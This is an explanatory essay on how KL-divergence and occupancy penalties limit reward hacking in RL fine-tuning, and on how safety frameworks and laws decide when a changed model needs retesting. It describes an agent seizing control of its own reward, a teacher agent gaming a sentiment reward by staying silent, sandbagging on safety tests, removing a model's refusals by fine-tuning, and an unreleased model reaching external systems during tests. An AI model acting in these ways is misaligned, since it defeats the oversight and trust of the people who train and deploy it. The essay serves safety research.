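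### When the reference is only an imitation

Even a KL limit that works as intended only keeps the policy close to the reference model, which may differ from the people whose behaviour it learned. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examine this gap in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, and a model that imitates the person takes it 1 per cent of the time. The person's divergence from the model is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation is very good by the usual training measure. An RL policy identical to the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person. Pretraining makes the person's divergence from the model small, and the KL penalty limits the policy's divergence from the model, but neither limits the policy's divergence from the person.

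A model that imitates a person can reasonably assign some probability to things the person would never do, because in a new situation it has too little information to rule them out. Cohen and colleagues show how an RL policy could exploit this. Their analysis uses an idealized imitator that treats every possible computer program as a possible explanation of the person's behaviour. Each program gets a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so simpler explanations count for more.

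For any program that fits the person's behaviour so far, there is a second program that behaves identically until an event that has never happened before, such as the agent gaining access to some new system, and then switches to maximizing the reward. Both programs fit the past data equally well. If the second is 20 bits longer, the imitator gives it at least about a millionth of the weight of the first. After the event, an RL policy can adopt the reward-maximizing behaviour with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, no matter how long it continues.

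The length of the extra code depends on how simple the event and the reward are to describe, and a rule for maximizing reward can be short. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Doubling the data would therefore justify almost no increase in the divergence budget.

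Cohen and colleagues assume that nearly maximal reward is dangerous because an agent might get it by taking control of how people assign its reward. If so, a safe limit has to keep the agent from getting nearly maximal reward, and only a tight limit on its total divergence over its lifetime would do that.

For a fixed β, the policy is penalised once for the switch but can collect the extra reward indefinitely. At β = 0.1, a switch that adds 14 nats of KL divergence incurs a penalty of 1.4. If the new behaviour yields 0.01 more reward per step, the extra reward offsets the penalty after 140 steps. At β = 1, this takes 1,400 steps. A larger coefficient delays the switch, but switching still gives a higher total, net of the penalty, if the agent runs for long enough.

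### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text. In a 256-token conversation, an RL agent wrote a teacher's lines, with Mixtral as its reference model, and Mixtral wrote a student's replies. After each reply, a sentiment classifier rated how positive it was, and the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on that rating.

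The team first tried a fixed KL coefficient. Once the agent found a good enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, but a coefficient large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning. They then built a policy that could not exceed a set total divergence per conversation, and trained it with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and empty turns are short, so many more fit into a conversation. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing added very little KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher used nearly all of its budget on the same strategy and succeeded only part of the time.

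With a KL budget of ten nats, an agent can make a behavior certain only if the reference model already shows it in at least one conversation out of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers repeatedly give no answer to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" even that often, as the agent did. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them.

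Mixtral without RL was also a better teacher. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose its conversations over the 10-nat agent's in 84.7 per cent of comparisons, and over the 20-nat agent's in 88.7 per cent. When the team lengthened the conversations without changing the total budget, the divergence per token fell, but silence became more frequent at 20 nats and stayed about as frequent at 10. They conclude that developers should consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

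The experiment supports the claim that RL can redirect an imitator toward simple behaviour with only a small KL divergence. It doesn't test whether reward-maximizing behaviour is generally simple, because silence is simple for unrelated reasons. The team ran only seven agents and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because it had learned too little.

### A more cautious reference

Cohen and colleagues don't recommend giving up KL, since any finite KL limit still rules out actions that are impossible under the reference. They prove that under a limit on total variation instead, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize expected reward, which are the actions they worry about. This happens even if the reference perfectly copies the trusted person.

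They instead propose changing the reference to an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. If three models assign an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0, the imitator assigns it 0, so no policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can take that action. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

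If the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the person has of taking it. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the person. This guarantee holds for any budget, so the remedy doesn't depend on a particular β.

Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for language. Training several models and taking the minimum might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities. The requests for help would become rarer over time but could still be a significant burden. A policy held this close to human behaviour also might never reach the best superhuman performance.

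### Plans or sentences?

The silent teacher is relevant to an argument in an online forum thread, *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*. The thread begins with a thought experiment about a device that brings about whatever outcome its owner describes. When asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building, the device blows up the building and throws her clear. The original poster suggests that modern RL makes such solutions less likely by limiting how much the probabilities of actions can change. A model trained to carry people out through the front door would be unlikely to try explosives unless something similar had worked before.

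Most of the methods discussed in the thread limit the size of each update, so a model can still reach explosives in small steps. According to one reply, even a penalty for diverging from a fixed reference works mostly at the level of sentences, so it prevents gibberish but still lets the model write long, beautiful paragraphs whose natural conclusion is to cheat.

KL divergence reflects changes in a model's plans as well as its wording. If the reference model cheats on a coding task in one attempt out of 1,000, a policy that always cheats in the same ways has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from it, even if its text is fluent. But at *DeepSeek-R1*'s coefficient of 0.001, the penalty is only 0.007, which is negligible if passing the tests earns a reward of 1. The penalty for gibberish is far larger because every token is improbable under the reference model.

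The reply is therefore right about the small coefficients in common use, but not about KL in general. The β of about 0.43 calculated earlier limits a wrongly rewarded response of the same rarity to one answer in 100, and it would limit cheating to the same rate. The objection does matter when choosing β, but a large coefficient would also restrain an honest solution that the reference model rarely finds.

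### Limiting what the policy brings about

The person who started the thread also pointed out that we really want to limit changes in outcomes rather than in actions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) develops a method that does this. The method compares the occupancy measures of the policy and the reference, which are distributions describing how often each one reaches a given situation and takes a given action there.

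A small change in a policy's actions can cause a large change in its occupancy, meaning how often it visits each state. Suppose that at every step the reference has a 1 per cent chance of an action that leads permanently to a bad situation, and the policy has a 2 per cent chance. The divergence is only 0.004 nats per step. After 100 steps, 87 per cent of the policy's runs are in the bad situation, compared with 63 per cent of the reference's. A simulation of diabetes treatment showed the same effect. The proxy reward included the cost of insulin, so the policy gave slightly less of it each time, and patients' glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

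Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing the average divergence between action distributions cannot guarantee against a fall in true reward. Whatever the coefficient, and whether the penalty uses KL or a related measure, there is an environment in which the penalized proxy reward rises while the true reward falls.

They replace KL with the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures,

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\rm ref}(s,a)}\right]-1,$$

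where μ(s,a) is how often a policy takes action a in situation s. Unlike KL, chi-squared rises steeply when a rare event becomes a million times as likely instead of a thousand.

Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the reference's own behaviour. If Δ_true and Δ_proxy are the policy's gains over the reference, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference, then

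$$\Delta_{\rm true}\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\Delta_{\rm proxy}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

If the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward has improved. Maximizing it amounts to maximizing the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with

$$\lambda=\sigma_{\rm proxy}\sqrt{1-r^2},$$

where σ_proxy is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference. The theorem therefore prescribes a coefficient based on how good the proxy is. With a standard deviation of 1, λ is 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5, 0.6 for 0.8, and 0.31 for 0.95.

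Suppose a reference model passes a test in 10 per cent of attempts, and passing has a correlation of 0.8 with being correct. A policy that always passes, and leaves the relative probabilities of the passing responses unchanged, has a χ² of 9 and a proxy gain of 3 standard deviations. Its true reward must rise by at least (3 − 0.6 × 3)/0.8 = 1.5 standard deviations. If the policy instead always gives a single passing response that the reference model gives once in 1,000 attempts, χ² is 999 and the lower bound is far below zero. The bound therefore guarantees an improvement for the first policy but not for the second, whose single response might be an exploit.

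The guarantee quickly becomes uninformative for rewards on a continuous scale. If the reward is normally distributed, sampling from the top 1 per cent of responses gives a χ² divergence of 99, and the bound is then positive only if r is above about 0.96.

### How the method performed

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in three simulations, a small artificial grid world, and a chat task. In the chat task, a small reward model provided the proxy reward and a larger one provided the true reward. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs for four of these tests.

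| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The occupancy penalty helped most in glucose control, where the action-level penalty did not improve on the reference. In chat, the difference between KL and chi-squared was smaller than the variation between KL runs. The team tried a range of coefficients for each method and reported the one with the best true reward, so the results are better evidence for the form of the penalty than for the formula for λ.

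In single-turn chat, the KL divergence over occupancy equals the one developers already use, because the policy doesn't influence which prompt it receives and only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The only remaining choice is between KL and chi-squared. For agents that use tools or hold long conversations, Laidlaw and colleagues expect the occupancy penalty to differ from the usual one. Adding up the usual divergence over a whole episode would recover some of the information lost by averaging it per step. In the 100-step example, the total is 0.17 nats.

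Occupancy is also harder to measure than token probabilities. The team trained a second network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the reference's and used its output to estimate the occupancy ratio, but the theorem assumes exact ratios. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) objects that the method optimizes against one fixed proxy, and proposes optimizing for all proxies with a given correlation to the true reward.

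A developer has to know r to use the formula for λ, but rare disasters hardly affect r. Suppose a proxy is perfect except that it gives an ordinary score to one disastrous response in a million, whose true reward is 100 standard deviations below average. That response accounts for 1 per cent of the variance in true reward, and the formula gives a λ of 0.1 if the proxy's standard deviation is 1. But a developer who estimated r from 10,000 responses would have a 99 per cent chance of missing the disastrous one. The proxy would then look perfect, and the formula would set the penalty to zero.

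## What safety frameworks and laws measure instead of divergence

Many developers of the most capable models publish a safety framework, a policy for deciding when a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger protection. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have adopted such a framework. The frameworks start from a level of harm, as a safety criterion should, but they tie it to what a model can do rather than to how far training has moved the model from its starting point.

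OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and describes abilities that could lead to such harm. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. At the higher "Critical" threshold, safeguards must also be in place during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses capability levels, which the company aims to detect throughout a model's life.

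### How Anthropic counted fine-tuning

A model can change after its developer has tested it, so a framework needs a rule for when to test again. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full reassessment after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements, such as better prompting.

Effective compute measures performance. A new model has four times the effective compute of an old one if it does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done with four times the training compute, however much compute the new model used. Anthropic defined effective compute for pretrained models and called measuring it an open research question.

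Anthropic counted calendar time for fine-tuning because it had no metric for the effect of improvements in fine-tuning. KL divergence would not have provided one, because it measures how much a model's output has changed, and a model can change its tone completely without learning to do anything new.

The interval was originally three months. After finishing one round of tests three days late, Anthropic extended it to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing, according to its record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). That reason is sensible, but it concerns the testers' workload. Anthropic did not estimate how much risk could build up in three extra months of fine-tuning.

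The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first version, from May 2024, aimed for evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic had similar concerns but chose a multiple of four, and the differences suggest that nobody could compute the multiple from a tolerated risk. Anthropic had also wanted its tests to leave a sixfold safety margin below each dangerous capability, but it dropped that figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support a precise number.

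One footnote in the 2025 policy comes close to a divergence budget because it limits further training for safety reasons, although the limit is measured by performance. If a model was just below a capability threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could restrict further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger protections were ready.

The same policy treated fine-tuning as a method of attack. Evaluators had to test models without harmlessness training, and at a minimum fine-tune them to refuse as little as possible, because someone who stole or jailbroke a model might achieve the same result. A tight KL penalty in Anthropic's own training would hardly affect such a test, since the evaluators remove the behaviour the penalty might have preserved. A tight penalty could matter more in a fine-tuning service. Anthropic warned that its safeguards might be impossible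 to certify if untrusted users could fine-tune a model without moderation.

### The current triggers

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and dropped both the fourfold rule and the six-month rule. Under version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly deployed model and internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

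Anthropic must write an analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. It then has 30 days to publish the analysis.

Version 3.4 sets no limit on KL divergence, and neither trigger has a numerical threshold. If fine-tuning made an internal model more deceptive but no more capable, the second trigger could still apply because it depends on risk. Reporting the same change in a public model could wait until the next scheduled report, because the first trigger depends on capability.

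In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). One reason was that an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By September, OpenAI had concluded from further evaluations that Astra did meet the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra*.

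An incident and a set of capability results prompted this stop, which was made for safety reasons. None of the KL coefficients in the chat and reasoning recipes led to a stop of this kind. OpenAI was also preparing a new version of its framework at the time. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment, sandboxing (running models in isolated systems), safeguards that block actions, and monitoring as the company's means of control from training to deployment.

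### Laws that count compute

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 are among the laws that built on company safety frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Both laws rely heavily on training compute to decide when a modified model needs fresh attention.

The AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as documenting it. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model counts as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of a fixed threshold instead. That threshold is 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, which puts the cutoff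 at about 3.3 × 10²⁴, and 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

The Commission wants to identify modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It uses compute as a proxy for that change and describes the one-third figure as indicative in its guidelines.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A developer that pretrained a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed that threshold after another 5 × 10²⁴, about 5 per cent more. The European test would ignore a modification of that size by an outside company, because it depends on the modification's share of compute, not the running total.

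California also requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, a trigger with no numerical threshold. The law leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit the California law and the European code of practice for general-purpose models.

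### A short harmful run and a long idle one

Compute and divergence can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. For example, Meta pretrained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 2 trillion tokens, but Qi, Panda and colleagues removed most of its refusals with six updates on 100 harmful examples.

Even if that run had processed 250,000 tokens, it would have used about one eight-millionth of the pretraining compute. The European cutoff of one third is 2.7 million times higher. Llama 2 at this size used just under 10²³ operations, so the example only illustrates the ratio. On the harmful test requests, the two-outcome inequality used earlier gives a divergence of at least 3.3 nats, well above the budget of 0.026 nats for a 5 per cent tolerance.

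Suppose another developer trains the original model with GRPO, without a KL penalty, on arithmetic problems that the model always gets right. All the answers in a group earn the same reward, so the policy doesn't change, even after about 670 billion tokens, by which point the training has used a third as much compute as pretraining did.

| Run | Compute, as a share of pretraining | Divergence on harmful requests | Harmful requests answered |
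|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | about 1 in 8 million | at least 3.3 nats | 87.9% |
| Arithmetic it already knows | about 1 in 3 | 0 | 1.5% |

Nobody would pay for the second run, but real runs can similarly waste much of their compute on problems that are too easy or too hard. The first run is the more serious failure for a compute rule, because it takes little compute and people do run it. A capability trigger would probably miss it too, because the model has become willing to help with harmful requests, which is different from becoming better at fulfilling them.

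Divergence can also miss harmful changes. It can stay tiny while a rare harm becomes ten times as common, and a developer who measured it only on arithmetic prompts might see almost no change after the harmful run. A test that counts harmful replies would catch that run directly, but only if it included the right requests.

### What developers disclose about training

Most publicly known KL coefficients come from research papers and reports on open models. Commercial developers of closed models have reasons to keep such details private. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had fine-tuned the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback but withheld further details of the training method, citing competition and safety.

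Developers publish their safety results mainly in system cards, which accompany a model's release, and Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports. Anthropic allows itself to redact training methods from the public version as intellectual property, which could include a KL coefficient or a stopping rule. It must disclose that a redaction exists, and outside experts who review a report see the text with only legally required cuts. But a full external review is mandatory only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the redactions hide something important to judging its risk.

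Training details would be relevant to the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models are unlikely to have hidden, severe misalignment. The report bases this partly on experience with earlier models, and also argues that the specific training processes are somewhat unlikely to have produced such misalignment. The argument from experience is stronger if the new models behave much like the old ones. A small measured divergence between them, on prompts where misalignment might appear, would be some evidence of that similarity, but it would be weak evidence of safety if the earlier models had undetected faults.

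### Which of these can an outsider check?

Compute is the easiest measure to check. A regulator can estimate it from the number of parameters and training tokens, or from the hardware and how long it ran. Before training starts, a company also knows roughly how much compute it will use, so it can tell whether a duty will apply.

An outsider can't check a divergence without the probabilities that both models assign to the same responses, which many commercial services don't provide. The outsider and the developer would also have to agree on a reference model, a set of prompts, and whether to measure per token or per response. A developer who wanted a low figure could choose prompts for which training had changed the model's responses little. These problems are smaller for open models, because anyone can download both versions and compare them on their own prompts.

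Capability tests need only access to the model, and they measure something people care about, but they can underestimate what a model can do. Anthropic admitted that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques such as best-of-n sampling, which might have revealed more ability. OpenAI lists sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a safety test than it would in real use, as a topic for further research. Company staff also make many of the final judgments. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the April 2026 update, says the framework has improved but criticises its reliance on internal judgment with little external accountability.

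Measuring divergence can help developers decide whether earlier test results still hold after a small update, since they update models far more often than they can test them thoroughly. If the divergence on a test's own prompts is 0.0002 nats, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that no pass rate or harm rate on that test has moved by more than one percentage point. Any fine-tuning that teaches a model much will exceed that figure, so the developer will have to run the tests again. A larger divergence doesn't show that anything has gone wrong, so it would make a poor legal definition of a dangerous modification.

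A divergence threshold could screen minor updates using little compute, with divergence measured on a fixed set of prompts that includes harmful requests. A large developer in California could adopt one without a change in the law by including it in its safety framework's definition of a substantial modification.
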